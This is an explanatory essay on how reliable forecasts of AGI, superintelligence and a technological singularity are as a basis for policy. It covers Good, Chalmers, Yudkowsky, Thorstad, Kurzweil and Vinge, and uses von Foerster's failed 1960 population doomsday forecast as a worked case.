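# The reliability of singularity and superintelligence timing forecasts as a basis for policy

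## What timing forecasts predict and how their reliability can be judged

A timing forecast predicts when artificial intelligence (AI) will reach a defined level of capability or have a defined effect on the world. The best-known forecasts concern superintelligence, AI that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, and the technological singularity, a supposed point at which technology changes too fast for the past to guide prediction. People have published such dates since the 1960s. The statistician I. J. Good expected a superintelligent machine before 2000. The science fiction writer Vernor Vinge predicted in 1993 that greater-than-human intelligence would arrive between 2005 and 2030. The philosopher Nick Bostrom made the case that superhuman AI would arrive within the first third of the 21st century, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil expected human-level AI by 2030.

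Some people now urge governments to act on dates like these. A date can support a decision only if it is clear what is predicted to happen then and there is some reason to trust the prediction.

### What is supposed to happen on the date

Forecasters use the word "timeline" for several things. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a review from the research organisation RAND, separates three stages. A capability exists once some system has it, probably inside the company that built the system. Deployment comes when the capability is part of widely used products and workflows. Societal transformation begins when productivity, labour markets or national security measurably change.

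The gaps between these stages can be long. In American manufacturing, productivity gains came two to four decades after the first adoption of electricity. The gaps might be much shorter for AI. ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, and a sufficiently capable system could help with its own deployment.

Mowshowitz (2026), a writer who follows the field, lists the point of no return as another target in *Quickly, There's No Time*, his survey of recent forecasts. After this point, human decisions can no longer change the outcome in practice. He lists it separately from a visible AI takeover, so people might pass it without noticing. It is arguably the date that matters most for policy, and it is also the hardest to observe.

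Even forecasters who define their target by capability alone use different thresholds. Sarma and colleagues use artificial general intelligence (AGI) for systems that match or beat humans at most economically valuable work, across many fields. Survey researchers prefer the term high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) but define it differently. Müller and Bostrom (2016), in *Future progress in artificial intelligence*, asked experts about a machine that could carry out "most human professions at least as well as a typical human". One expert replied that they could not say what a typical human is. For most of its respondents, the survey behind *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022) set the threshold at doing more than 90% of economically relevant tasks better than the median person paid to do them. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024), in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, required unaided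 machines to accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers.

*How Long Before Superintelligence?* (Bostrom, 1998) defines superintelligence as an intellect "much smarter than the best human brains in practically every field", which excludes companies and scientific communities. Other authors require far more.

Two people with identical beliefs can name different years. Suppose two analysts both expect that in 2030 a laboratory will build a system that can do most paid work. Both also expect most firms to use it by 2036, job statistics to show the effect by 2040, and machines to beat humans at the last manual task in 2050. Asked when "human-level AI" will arrive, one thinks of AGI and answers 2030, while the other thinks of HLMI in the strict sense and answers 2050. A newspaper could easily report this as a twenty-year disagreement, although both analysts expect the same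 events. Grace and colleagues found a similar gap in real data, with an aggregate date of 2047 when they asked about all tasks and 2116 when they asked about all occupations. Definitions don't explain every difference, since Sarma and colleagues found that people with similar training still disagree widely when looking at the same evidence.

### Good's argument for an intelligence explosion

Many of the later dates lean on an argument that Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, set out in a few sentences. In steps, it goes:

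1. An ultraintelligent machine is one that far surpasses all the intellectual activities of any human, however clever.
2. Designing machines is one of those intellectual activities.
3. An ultraintelligent machine could therefore design better machines than humans can.
4. Those machines could design better ones still. The result is an "intelligence explosion" that leaves human intelligence far behind.

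Good concluded that humans would never have to invent anything after the first such machine, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". Later authors tend to leave out this condition when they quote the passage.

Good's argument includes no year or rate. He separately judged it "more probable than not" that someone would build the machine within the twentieth century, and he labelled this judgement as opinion.

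In *The Singularity*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2010) distinguishes AI of at least average human intelligence, AI+ that is more intelligent than any human, and AI++ that is as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. His premises are that there will be AI before long, that AI+ will follow soon after, and that AI++ will follow soon after that. Each premise holds only "absent defeaters", which include disasters, lack of motivation and active prevention. Government restrictions on AI research are a form of active prevention, so a date derived this way assumes that nobody successfully intervenes.

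Chalmers considers the most crucial assumption to be what he calls the proportionality thesis, that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the capacity to design intelligent systems. The thesis could fail if intelligence has an upper limit, if more intelligent systems are not better designers, or if returns diminish. For example, if one generation improves on its predecessor by 10%, the next by 5%, the next by 2.5%, and so on, even infinitely many generations would produce a total gain of only about 21%. Good's loop would continue, but without an intelligence explosion.

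In *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013), the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky treats the same issue as one of returns on investment. He borrows the multiplication factor *k* from nuclear physics, where it is the average number of new neutrons that each neutron produces. For AI, *k* is how much further improvement each improvement makes possible. If *k* is below one, self-improvement gradually stops. If it is slightly above one, growth is steady and roughly exponential, like the world economy's. If it is well above one and the returns come quickly, the result is an intelligence explosion.

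Yudkowsky, who defends the explosion thesis, thinks we probably can't know the date of an intelligence explosion. He uses a physical example, which he says is not an argument by analogy, to show how much timing can depend on a small factor. The first nuclear reactor ran at *k* = 1.0006, and its neutron level doubled every two minutes. It grew that slowly because a small share of neutrons arrive late. If the prompt neutrons alone had given the same *k*, the level would have doubled every tenth of a second.

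In *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that the growth assumptions are too strong. He points out that ordinary exponential growth is often too slow for an intelligence explosion. At 2% a year, intelligence would take almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and even if it doubled every two years, it would take 20 years. Most advocates therefore assume hyperbolic growth, which reaches infinity at a finite date. In one such model, by Bostrom, intelligence grows a thousandfold within 17.9 months and becomes infinite at 18 months.

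Thorstad counters with evidence that good ideas get harder to find. Computer chips improved at a steady exponential rate between 1971 and 2014, but research productivity in semiconductors fell by a factor of eighteen, so maintaining that rate required enormous increases in labour and capital.

This is good evidence against assuming that progress takes no extra effort. It is weaker evidence against Good's loop, because in the loop AI itself supplies the extra research labour. Yudkowsky makes a similar reply to historical comparisons, arguing that humans could never use their discoveries to give themselves larger or faster brains. The outcome depends on whether the supply of machine researchers grows faster than the problems get harder, and none of these authors had measurements of that. This gap is serious for timing forecasts because the choice of growth law alone can change a forecast from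 twenty years to eighteen months.

### Median, mode and interval

A forecaster who is honest about this uncertainty gives a probability for each year instead of a single date. Here is an invented example for some defined level of AI.

| Year of arrival | Probability | Cumulative probability |
|---|---|---|
| 2027 | 6% | 6% |
| 2028 | 12% | 18% |
| 2029 | 10% | 28% |
| 2030 | 8% | 36% |
| 2031 | 6% | 42% |
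| 2032 | 5% | 47% |
| 2033 | 4% | 51% |
| 2034–2040 | 19% | 70% |
| 2041–2060 | 15% | 85% |
| Later or never | 15% | 100% |

The mode, the most likely year, is 2028. The median, the year in which the cumulative probability passes 50%, is 2033. The median is later because arrival can't come much before 2027 but can come much later. An 80% interval, which leaves out 10% of the probability at each end, starts in 2028 and has no end date before 2060.

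Both "most likely in 2028" and "82% likely not to have happened by the end of 2028" accurately describe this forecast. The mode is also sensitive to small changes. If the forecaster moves three percentage points from 2028 to 2029, the mode moves a year later and the median stays the same.

People do confuse the mode with the median. *AI 2027* is a scenario published in April 2025 by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. According to *Introducing AI 2027*, lead author Daniel Kokotajlo's median had already moved to 2028 by then, but the scenario kept 2027 because it was still his mode. In January 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead complained in *Clarifying How Our AI Timelines Forecasts Have Changed Since AI 2027* that the *Guardian*, the *Washington Post* and other newspapers had compared the group's old mode with the output of a new model run at median settings. They conceded that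 they hadn't displayed the comparable numbers very prominently. With the invented distribution above, the same mistake would produce an apparent five-year delay even if no one had changed their mind.

### What would make a forecast reliable

A forecast needs a resolution rule, a test fixed in advance that determines whether the event has happened, but such rules are hard to write. Grace and colleagues told respondents to consider feasibility, not adoption. This keeps economic considerations out of the answer, but it also means that HLMI could arrive without anyone having built the machines that would prove it. Forecasting platforms such as Metaculus write concrete tests instead. As Sarma and colleagues note, these tests set a narrower target that is easier to reach. This probably makes the platforms' dates earlier.

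Forecasters also need to be calibrated, meaning that about 70% of the events to which they give a 70% chance should happen. Checking this requires many forecasts whose outcomes are known. If a perfectly calibrated forecaster gives each of ten independent events a 70% chance, exactly five will happen about one time in ten, and the forecaster will look overconfident just because of bad luck.

A useful forecaster is well calibrated and also beats a naive baseline, such as "the recent trend continues" or "nothing changes", because someone can be well calibrated just by repeating the obvious. Sarma and colleagues cite Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala's older analysis of 95 predictions about AI timing, which found that experts' forecasts were indistinguishable from those of non-experts and from past predictions that had already failed.

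Finally, a small, reasonable change to a forecast's assumptions should not greatly change its result. Suppose a dangerous capability is ten doublings away on some measure. It would arrive in a little over three years if the measure doubles every four months, but in nearly six if it doubles every seven. A short run of noisy data may not show which rate is right, and neither estimate accounts for uncertainty about whether ten doublings is the right distance. Sarma and colleagues rate specific predicted years "Low" for robustness because of this sensitivity to assumptions and the lack of a track record. They rate growth in computing power and the general movement of forecasts towards earlier dates "High". The ratings concern how consistent and independent each signal is, so a "High" doesn't mean that the signal can predict a year.

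### Judging a forecast of something that happens once

The arrival of AGI can't supply a calibration record, because it happens at most once, and that single data point would come too late to help. Even a clear miss may prove little. Good gave only better-than-even odds that an ultraintelligent machine would be built in the twentieth century. None was, but events with a 55% chance often fail to happen. If governments restrict AI development and the predicted year passes without AGI, the forecaster can also fairly reply that the forecast assumed no restrictions.

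The remaining way to judge reliability is to score intermediate forecasts of benchmark results, spending on computing, the length of tasks AI can complete, and the share of AI research that AI performs. These forecasts resolve within months or years, and there can be enough of them to show how well calibrated a forecaster is. A forecaster who keeps getting them wrong loses credibility about the final date.

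Success in forecasting near-term benchmarks is weaker evidence that a forecaster is right about AGI timing. Two forecasters could agree on every benchmark result for the next two years and still differ by twenty years on AGI, because one expects a strong feedback loop and the other expects bottlenecks. Their benchmark record would not show which of them is right about AGI. Intermediate forecasts help most when they concern the disputed step, such as how much faster AI research goes when AI does more of it.

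### A deadline, a weight or a scenario

How much of this reliability a policymaker needs depends on what the forecast is for.

Setting a deadline is the most demanding use of a forecast. Suppose a government decides to have safeguards finished "before AGI arrives in 2033", the median year in the invented distribution used earlier. Safeguards that are ready at the end of 2032 have a 47% chance of being too late. For a 90% chance of being in time, they would have to be ready by the end of 2027. A deadline works only if the forecast interval is narrow and the forecasters' record justifies that precision.

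A probability can instead serve as a weight in a decision. Suppose a precaution costs 5 units and would prevent a loss of 100 if the event came within ten years. It is worth taking at any probability above 5%, so someone who believes 15% and someone who believes 50% should both take it. If it costs 30, the threshold rises to 30% and only the second person should take it. The forecast needs to be calibrated only well enough to show whether the true probability is above the threshold. However, Sarma and colleagues warn that if the imagined loss is catastrophic enough, the asymmetry between acting early and acting late can justify almost any level of spending.

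A forecast needs the least accuracy when it serves only as a scenario to prepare for, much as defence planners work through contingencies without first agreeing how likely they are. The forecast year need not be right, as long as the scenario is plausible and serious enough to be worth the effort. Mowshowitz thinks a plan is bad if it assumes more time than a 2027 arrival of superintelligence would allow, and also bad if it has no fallback in case superintelligence has not arrived by the end of that year. But no government can afford to prepare for every plausible scenario, so governments need rough probabilities to choose among them.

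## A 1960 forecast of a population singularity in November 2026

Most timing forecasts can't be scored yet, but one well-known singularity date has passed. In *Doomsday*, a 1960 paper in *Science*, Heinz von Foerster, a physicist at the University of Illinois, and his students Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot calculated that the human population would approach infinity on Friday, 13 November 2026. Their equation for population growth has the same hyperbolic form as the models of an intelligence explosion that Thorstad criticises.

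### How a growth curve reaches infinity

Biologists often assume that crowding slows growth. Fruit flies in a milk bottle compete for food, so their numbers level off. Von Foerster and his students supposed that humans differ because they communicate. People form coalitions against nature, and a larger coalition copes better, so each additional person slightly raises the growth rate for everyone. With *N* for the number of people and *t* for time, the law is:

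dN/dt = aN^(1+k)

The growth rate per person is aN^k. If *k* is zero, the rate is the constant *a*, and growth is exponential. The population doubles at regular intervals and becomes enormous, but it is finite at every date.

If *k* is above zero, the growth rate rises with the population. The consequence is easiest to see by following 1/N^k, which shrinks as *N* grows:

d(1/N^k)/dt = −kN^(−k−1) × aN^(1+k) = −ka

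The powers of *N* cancel, so 1/N^k falls at a constant rate. It must therefore reach zero at a definite date, when *N* becomes infinite. The waiting time is 1 divided by the product of *k* and the current growth rate. If growth starts at 2% a year, *k* = 1 gives a wait of 50 years. The first doubling takes 25 years, the next 12.5, the next 6.25, and infinitely many doublings fit into the 50 years. With *k* = 0.1 the wait is 500 years, and with *k* = 0.01 it is 5,000. Any positive *k* produces a date, but if *k* is small the date may be too remote to matter to anyone alive.

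To estimate the constants, the three authors fitted the curve to 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958. In the notation used here, *k* came out at about 1.01. (They defined their own *k* the other way up and reported 0.990 ± 0.009.) The fitted curve is:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

The formula estimates world population by dividing 179 billion by roughly the number of years left until November 2026. Data spanning two millennia deviated from the curve by only about 7%, which is impressive for such a simple formula. The authors calculated that Charlemagne could have used it to predict the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own margin of error at about ten years, because they extrapolated only 4% beyond their last observation.

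That 4% is measured in years. In population, the extrapolation was enormous, because the fitted curve doubles about five times between the year 1 and 1960 and infinitely many times between 1960 and 2026. The authors also knew that the law could not hold for all dates. When they ran it backwards for fun, it placed the first human about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began.

### Thirty years on schedule

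The table compares the fitted curve with the actual population. The actual 1960 figure comes from Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, and the actual 1974 and 2022 figures come from the mathematician Hart (2026), in *News just in*. The other three are linear interpolations between Hart's two figures, so they are approximate.

| Year | Fitted curve (billions) | Actual population (billions) |
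|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1974 | 3.5 | 4.0 |
| 1990 | 5.0 | 5.3 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2016 | 16.9 | 7.5 |
| 2022 | 37.3 | 8.0 |

For three decades the actual population exceeded the forecast. The mathematician Willms, in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*, found that it still did in 1994, halfway to the date. The historian Alan MacEachern told Gibbs that the forecast's accuracy began to falter around 1993. The actual and forecast curves cross at about that time, so the small difference between the two accounts probably comes from the choice of population data. After that the forecast failed quickly. *In 1960, scientists predicted the world would end on November 13, 2026* (DeGeurin, 2026) reports that a month before the predicted date, the fitted curve stood at about two trillion people, while the real population was around 8.3 billion.

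The population growth rate stopped rising long before the population fell below the forecast curve. The curve requires the rate to keep rising, from about 1.5% a year in 1960 to 3% in 1994, but it peaked in the 1960s, as Shendruk (2026) points out in *Good news! The world won't end on Nov. 13, 2026*. The population had started slightly above the curve and grew faster than the curve until the mid-1970s, building a lead that took about twenty years to disappear. By Hart's doubling times, the population took 48 years to grow from two to four billion and another 48 to grow from four to eight billion. The second doubling takes 23 years on the fitted curve.

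Umpleby's list of articles in *Papers on World Population* includes his own 1987 contribution to *Science*, "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule". The title was correct, but population growth had stopped accelerating about two decades earlier, so anyone who checked only the totals would have been misled.

### The exact day and the margin of error

The fitted date was 2026.87, with a stated error of plus or minus 5.50 years. *Globalization and Mathematical Modeling of Global Evolution* converts the decimal to 13 November and calls the 1960 paper's title a public-relations masterpiece. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs that 13 November was von Foerster's birthday and that the exact day was a joke. Both explanations can be true, because a date rounded to two decimals covers nearly four days, which left room to choose a day in the middle of November. But the error range covers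 about 4,000 days, and the data gave little more support to 13 November than to the days around it.

The forecast's error range was far too narrow because it measured only how precisely the data determined the constants, assuming that the law was right and would continue to hold. Moving the date 5.5 years later, with the other constants unchanged, still gives 11.2 billion people in 2016, about 50% more than the actual number. Confidence intervals from fitted curves often have this problem because they don't include the chance that the curve is the wrong one.

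The paper drew critical letters in *Science* in 1961, and demographers and natural scientists argued for decades afterwards. Demographers built their projections from fertility and mortality, while the natural scientists emphasised people's ability to enlarge their resources by communicating. The demographers' method was better for anticipating the forecast's failure, because looking at births and deaths separately shows a limit on growth that a curve fitted to total population does not. Hart puts the birth rate in 1960 at 32 per thousand people. At that rate, the population could grow by at most 3.2% a year even if nobody died, and the fitted curve requires faster growth than that from 1996. By 2016 it requires about 9% a year, so the birth rate would have had to rise several-fold from a level that was already very high.

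Willms later added the data since 1960 and found that they no longer supported the model. He proposed equations with up to five adjustable constants, in which growth eventually levels off. Extra constants help a curve fit the data, so the better fit is only modest evidence that these equations will forecast better.

### A warning about birth rates

Von Foerster and his students wanted a control mechanism, a "peoplo-stat", to hold the population at a steady level. They thought the level itself was of secondary importance. A steady population requires births to match deaths, and since nobody was trying to shorten lives, they concluded that the birth rate had to fall by about half, to just over two children per family. They urged an early start because the gap between births and deaths was widening "every minute". They mentioned several proposals already in circulation, including legislation,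 heavy taxes on families with more than two children, and space travel. They joked that the space travellers could get no permit to re-enter.

It is unclear how much coercion they had in mind. *Doomsday in 2026 A.D*, a 1960 news report in Time, described such taxes as a method von Foerster considered comparatively painless. MacEachern (2026), in *Dr. Doom and the Housewife*, found a more liberal answer in von Foerster's papers. A woman in Nova Scotia, unwillingly pregnant in middle age, had written to him that overpopulation would soon be under control if women could have only the children they wanted, and he replied that he agreed wholeheartedly.

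Her letter described what happened next better than the equation did. Hart reports that the birth rate has halved since 1960, to 16 per thousand, and that women now have 2.2 children on average, down from five. Cohen told Gibbs that von Foerster had not allowed for people choosing to have fewer children. This criticism fits the equation, which has no term for choice, but it fits the paper less well, because the paper ends by calling for lower birth rates.

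*Time* reported in 1960 that von Foerster did not believe the paper's date. The strongest testimony comes from Luis Rocha, who knew von Foerster and discussed the paper with him. In *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation* (2026), Rocha describes the 1960 paper as a tongue-in-cheek way of urging people to act on population growth before finite resources forced them to. He objects that Javier Birchenall's 2026 retrospective in *Science*, "Demographic 'doomsday' misses the mark", covers the paper's modelling innovation, successes and eventual failure but not its humour. Rocha also thinks von Foerster's larger point was that past data can't predict systems that adapt and regulate themselves.

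The paper's wording partly supports him. Its subtitle says that population will approach infinity only if it continues to grow as before. That makes it a projection, which works out what follows from an assumption, whereas a forecast also commits to the assumption. But the paper also says that doomsday could be predicted to within about ten years, and von Foerster defended it vigorously. MacEachern, who notes that von Foerster had trained as a magician, says he never broke character. He wrote a withering rebuttal to one letter and had to revise it hurriedly when he learned the letter was a joke.

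The advice to lower birth rates did not depend on the date. No population can grow forever on a finite planet, so the case would have been much the same with a doomsday in 2126. The date added urgency, which could have been harmful. Some people in those decades favoured measures as drastic as licensing childbirth, and a close, precise deadline makes such measures easier to defend. The deadline was also the least reliable part of the paper, though the paper's curve would have given a planner a good estimate of how many people would need food and housing in 1990.

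### The broken loop from people to ideas

The blogger Scott Alexander, drawing on a conversation with the AI researcher Paul Christiano, connects the failed forecast to economic growth. In their account, more people had more ideas, better ideas raised production, and the extra food supported more people. This feedback loop made the world economy accelerate along with the population, and its shrinking doubling times also pointed towards infinite growth in the early 21st century. Kurzweil's singularity forecast rests on a similar pattern of acceleration.

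The feedback loop between population and economic growth broke around 1960, when economic growth stopped producing a matching increase in the number of people who could make discoveries. Families had fewer children than they could feed, and there is a limit to how fast humans can reproduce in any case. Machines such as tractors replaced some of the missing labour but couldn't invent anything. The economy continued to grow, but without the acceleration needed for a singularity.

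AI might repair the loop if companies could pay for more computing power to run more AI researchers, whose discoveries could then earn the money to run still more. The AI would not have to be much smarter than humans, since the missing element after 1960 was a growing supply of minds. Alexander calls the argument very speculative and expects that some other bottleneck would eventually appear.

This reading would explain why two trends changed at about the same time. But estimates of ancient populations and economies are rough, and a single shared turning point isn't enough to show what caused it. Thorstad's objection that good ideas get harder to find would also still apply if the loop were repaired.

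### What carries over to forecasts about AI

The 1960 paper is not evidence that AI forecasts will fail too. Shendruk assembled about 280 dated doomsday predictions, including von Foerster's as a recent example of an old tradition, and concluded that such dates are poor guides to the future. However, most of the predictions on her list were religious, and a list of past doomsdays can contain only failures, because nobody would be left to record a correct prediction. The list is therefore little help in estimating how often forecasts based on measurements of technology come true.

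The cause of the 1960 forecast's failure may not apply to AI either. Population growth stopped accelerating because of separate decisions by millions of couples, and no organisation was trying to keep it accelerating. AI companies are spending enormous sums to continue their trend. In *The Doom Franchise*, Recht (2026) compares AI doom forecasts with the population models of the 1970s, but argues that the AI scenarios largely restate the companies' own targets and calls them "design documents, not forecasts". He means this as a criticism, but it is also a reason to expect that AI trends could last longer than the acceleration in population growth did, although companies miss their targets too, and governments can intervene.

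The 1960 forecast does show how to test a forecast that AI progress will accelerate because AI improves AI. The test is whether each doubling takes less time than the one before, and whether AI's contribution to research is the reason. It is not enough for capabilities to match the predicted curve this year, because the population matched its curve for thirty years before departing from it. An infinite value on a given date should count as the point by which the model must have broken down, not as a description of what will happen then.

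The 1960 data also can't provide the value of *k* for AI research, which matters most for forecasting the date of an AI singularity. The fitted value described how extra people affected growth in a mostly agricultural world, and there is no reason for AI research to have the same value. If AI did restore the loop in an economy growing at 2% a year, the singularity would be 50 years away with *k* = 1 and 500 years away with *k* = 0.1. Direct measurements of how much AI speeds up research, such as the November 2026 estimate from the AI company Anthropic, are more relevant to forecasting that date than two thousand years of population history.

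## Accelerating returns and the argument from layered infrastructure

The best-known singularity date is 2045. Ray Kurzweil, the inventor who proposed it, extrapolated the falling price of computing and then picked the level at which he thought human life would change beyond recognition. Von Foerster and his students instead took their date from a curve that reaches infinity. Kurzweil's date depends on how long the price trend lasts and on whether he picked the right level.

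### The law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil (2001), in *The Law of Accelerating Returns*, treats technology as an evolutionary process that speeds itself up. In steps, the argument is:

1. People build new technology with the tools that earlier technology gave them. For example, engineers use computers to design better computers.
2. Any single technology follows an S-curve. It improves slowly at first, then quickly, and levels off as it nears its limits.
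3. When one technology levels off, engineers switch to another with more room to improve, and a new S-curve begins.
4. The envelope, a line drawn along the tops of the successive S-curves, keeps rising exponentially even though every single curve ends.
5. Success attracts money, which speeds up progress further, so the growth rate itself increases.

Kurzweil's main evidence is a graph of how many calculations per second $1,000 would buy, based on 49 calculators and computers from across the twentieth century. The machines span five technologies: electromechanical calculators, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits. Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of transistors on a chip, covers only integrated circuits, and Kurzweil expected it to end by 2019. Computing per dollar doubled every three years between 1910 and 1950, every two years between 1950 and 1966, and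 about every year by 2000.

He also gives a simple model. Let *V* be computing power per dollar and *W* the accumulated knowledge of how to build computers. If *V* is proportional to *W*, and computers add to knowledge in proportion to their power, then for some constant *c*:

dW/dt = cW

This is ordinary exponential growth. If spending on computers, *N*, also grows exponentially, the equation becomes:

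dW/dt = cNW

The growth rate is now cN, which rises exponentially. Kurzweil calls this double exponential growth. It is faster than any exponential but finite at every date, so his model has no singularity in the mathematical sense. The philosopher Toby Ord notes in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) that Kurzweil thought infinite growth unlikely in a finite world.

In the model, a given amount of computing always adds the same amount of knowledge, which leaves out Thorstad's point that good ideas get harder to find.

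### How Kurzweil reached 2029 and 2045

Kurzweil predicted that AI would match human intelligence in 2029. *A singularity q + a* (Kurzweil, 2005) splits the problem into hardware and software. For hardware, he estimated the brain's computing power and expected $1,000 to buy that much by 2020. For software, he expected researchers to reverse-engineer the brain. The resolution of brain scans was doubling roughly every year, so he expected working models of the whole brain by the mid-2020s. He concluded that the hardware and software would be ready by the end of the 2020s.

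Kurzweil's argument about software is much weaker than his argument about hardware. In *Kurzweil, The Singularity is Near* (2015), the research group AI Impacts points out that he shows software improving "fast" in some sense, but never measures the improvement in years or compares it with the hardware trend.

AI Impacts also reconstructed the calculation behind 2045 from his 2005 book:

- In the early 2030s, $1,000 will buy at least 10^17 calculations per second. The world will spend about $10^12 a year on computing, which is a billion times $1,000, so each year's new computers will add at least 10^26 calculations per second. That is Kurzweil's estimate for all living human brains combined.
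- By the mid-2040s, $1,000 alone will buy 10^26 calculations per second. Each year's new computers will then have a billion times the capacity of all human brains.

Kurzweil says the singularity won't come in the early 2030s because intelligence won't yet have expanded profoundly enough. AI Impacts finds it unclear why matching every human brain on Earth would not be disruptive, or why a billion is the right multiple. That multiple makes more sense as an upper bound, since something disruptive should already have happened by that point.

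Kurzweil used to say that people would multiply their intelligence a billionfold by 2045, but the publisher Penguin describes his later book as predicting a millionfold increase by the same year. That thousandfold difference is ten doublings, or about ten years at the one doubling a year that he assumed in 2005.

Kurzweil's hardware forecast has held up fairly well. In a statement reprinted in *Ray Kurzweil*, a web page that collects his recent remarks, he says computing per dollar increased 75 quadrillion times between a 1939 machine and a current Nvidia chip. The formula in his 2001 essay implies a gain roughly ten times larger. At the growth rate he expected for the 2020s, a tenfold gain takes only about three years. Comparing two machines is a weak test, but it suggests that hardware is a few years behind his forecast, not decades.

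Kurzweil's brain-scanning forecast failed. According to *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025), a book chapter critical of Kurzweil, the best non-invasive scans of living brains in 2024 were not appreciably sharper than in 2000. AI improved anyway, because developers trained large neural networks on enormous amounts of data without first working out how the brain works. If human-level AI arrives in 2029, as Kurzweil predicted, it will have come by a different route than he expected. Its arrival on that date would still be some evidence for his method, since cheap computing made the training affordable.

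In 2002 the software entrepreneur Mitch Kapor bet Kurzweil, with $20,000 at stake, that no machine would pass the Turing test by 2029. In the test, a computer tries to pass for human in conversation. Press and Appearances' *How hard should the Turing test be?* (2014) reports that when a chatbot called Eugene Goostman passed an easier version, Kurzweil rejected the result even though it favoured him. In October 2025, forecasters on Metaculus answering Barnett's question *Before 2030, will an AI complete the Turing Test* (2020) put the chance that a machine passes the agreed test in time at 85%. The bet will settle part of the question, since passing would show that a machine can converse like a person, which is less than being able to do everything a person can.

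### Vinge's thirty years

Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, relied on the same hardware trend but did much less calculation. He expected greater-than-human intelligence within thirty years, largely because computers had improved along a steady curve for decades. He cited a 1992 workshop where most participants thought hardware would match the brain in ten to forty years. He thought the greater intelligence could be an AI, but it could also emerge if large computer networks "wake up", people merge closely with their computers, or biologists improve the human brain.

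Vinge knew that AI enthusiasts had been making similar claims for thirty years. For example, Good had written in 1962 that a machine able to design better machines was likely by 1978. Vinge added that he would be surprised if the event came before 2005 or after 2030, so that nobody could accuse him of always placing it thirty years ahead.

The thirty years ended in March 2023, and nothing with greater-than-human intelligence in all areas existed by then. The paper's abstract makes a weaker forecast, that people would only have the "technological means" to create such an intelligence. That version is almost impossible to score, because nobody can say for certain what a different project could have built with the computers of 2023. The paper's outer limit of 2030 has not passed, so the forecast has missed its central date but has not failed completely.

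Vinge also predicted that, if he was wrong, hardware improvement would begin to level off in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate the increasingly complex work of designing chips. Computing per dollar kept rising instead, which counts modestly in his favour. His later *Talk for USENIX'05, April 2005* (2005) presents the singularity as one of several scenarios, the one in which exponential hardware growth lasts long enough to produce humanity's successors. This fits his evidence better than a date does, because he could not infer from the hardware trend how long it would last.

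### What machine intelligence inherits

Kurzweil and Vinge both depend on a single curve. A broader argument starts from everything that AI developers did not have to build.

Electric grids took decades to spread. Once they existed, chip factories and computers could connect to them. Cheap chips made it affordable to link computers into networks. Billions of people used the networks to publish text, pictures and code, which accumulated as data. Cloud computing then allowed a small company to rent thousands of processors by the hour without building a data centre. Each layer made the next one cheaper and faster to build. An AI developer starts with power, processors and training data already in place, and can deliver a finished product to most of the world within days. The engineers who built the first power stations had none of this, which is another reason AI might raise productivity sooner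 than electricity did.

The computer scientist Jacopo Pantaleoni has developed this argument in most detail for the computing layers. He worked for more than 15 years as a principal scientist at Nvidia, according to his publisher, Mimesis International (*A unique perspective on this time of change*). *The Quickest Revolution* (Pantaleoni, 2023) is a history of the computing revolution, and he returned to its central argument in a later essay, *The Intelligence Infrastructure*.

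In the essay, Pantaleoni argues that the quantity that matters is throughput, the usable computation a whole system delivers per unit of time and cost, rather than the quantity Moore's law tracks. Throughput depends on chips, memory, connections between chips, software and data-centre design, and gains in these layers multiply. If five layers each improve by 20%, the whole system improves by about 150%. Pantaleoni says that in 2021, when others were announcing the end of Moore's law, he was predicting that progress would speed up. Growth has since moved from the single chip to the data centre. Training runs that needed tens of thousands of processors in 2023 were followed by plans for clusters of 100,000 or more.

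Some of Pantaleoni's evidence measures spending, so it supports a weaker conclusion. He cites a forecast that large American technology companies would spend over $360 billion on AI infrastructure and research in 2025. A company that buys ten times as many chips gets more computing, but not necessarily more per dollar. Pantaleoni also worries that some of the demand is circular. Nvidia pledges money to OpenAI, OpenAI pledges to buy servers from Oracle, and Oracle buys Nvidia's chips. If investors lost confidence, growth could slow without reaching any physical limit.

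The layered argument doesn't commit anyone to a date for a singularity. Pantaleoni, its most detailed advocate, gives no date and dismisses speculation about a singularity as mysticism. He attributes exponential growth in computing to the market in which companies produce it. Rodrigues (2024), who reviewed his book for the London School of Economics, reports that it also criticises "blind" faith in technological progress.

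### Necessary layers, shorter steps and a date

People who do use the argument to support a date combine three claims that need different evidence.

The layers were necessary, since nobody could have trained a modern AI system without electricity, chips and a great deal of stored data. But we can infer only the order of events from this. Telescopes need glass, for example, and people made glass for thousands of years before anyone built a telescope.

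The claim that each layer shortens the next step is plausible, and good evidence supports it for some layers. Renting a processor, for example, is quicker than building a data centre. But as with machine researchers, better tools shorten a step only if they improve faster than the problems get harder.

To fix a date, someone would also have to know how much shorter each step gets. Suppose the first step takes 40 years and each later step takes a fixed fraction *r* of the time of the one before. The total is:

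40 + 40r + 40r² + … = 40/(1 − r)

If *r* is below one, infinitely many steps fit into a finite time. The table shows the total time for several values of *r*, and the end date if the first step began with the spread of electricity in 1880.

| Fraction *r* | Total time | End date |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 80 years | 1960 |
| 0.6 | 100 years | 1980 |
| 0.75 | 160 years | 2040 |
| 0.8 | 200 years | 2080 |
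| 0.9 | 400 years | 2280 |

Kurzweil's forecast date of 2029 requires an *r* of about 0.73, and his date of 2045 requires about 0.76. Nobody can measure the pace of technological history that precisely. The forecast date also becomes more sensitive to *r* as *r* approaches one, so that going from 0.90 to 0.91 adds 44 years.

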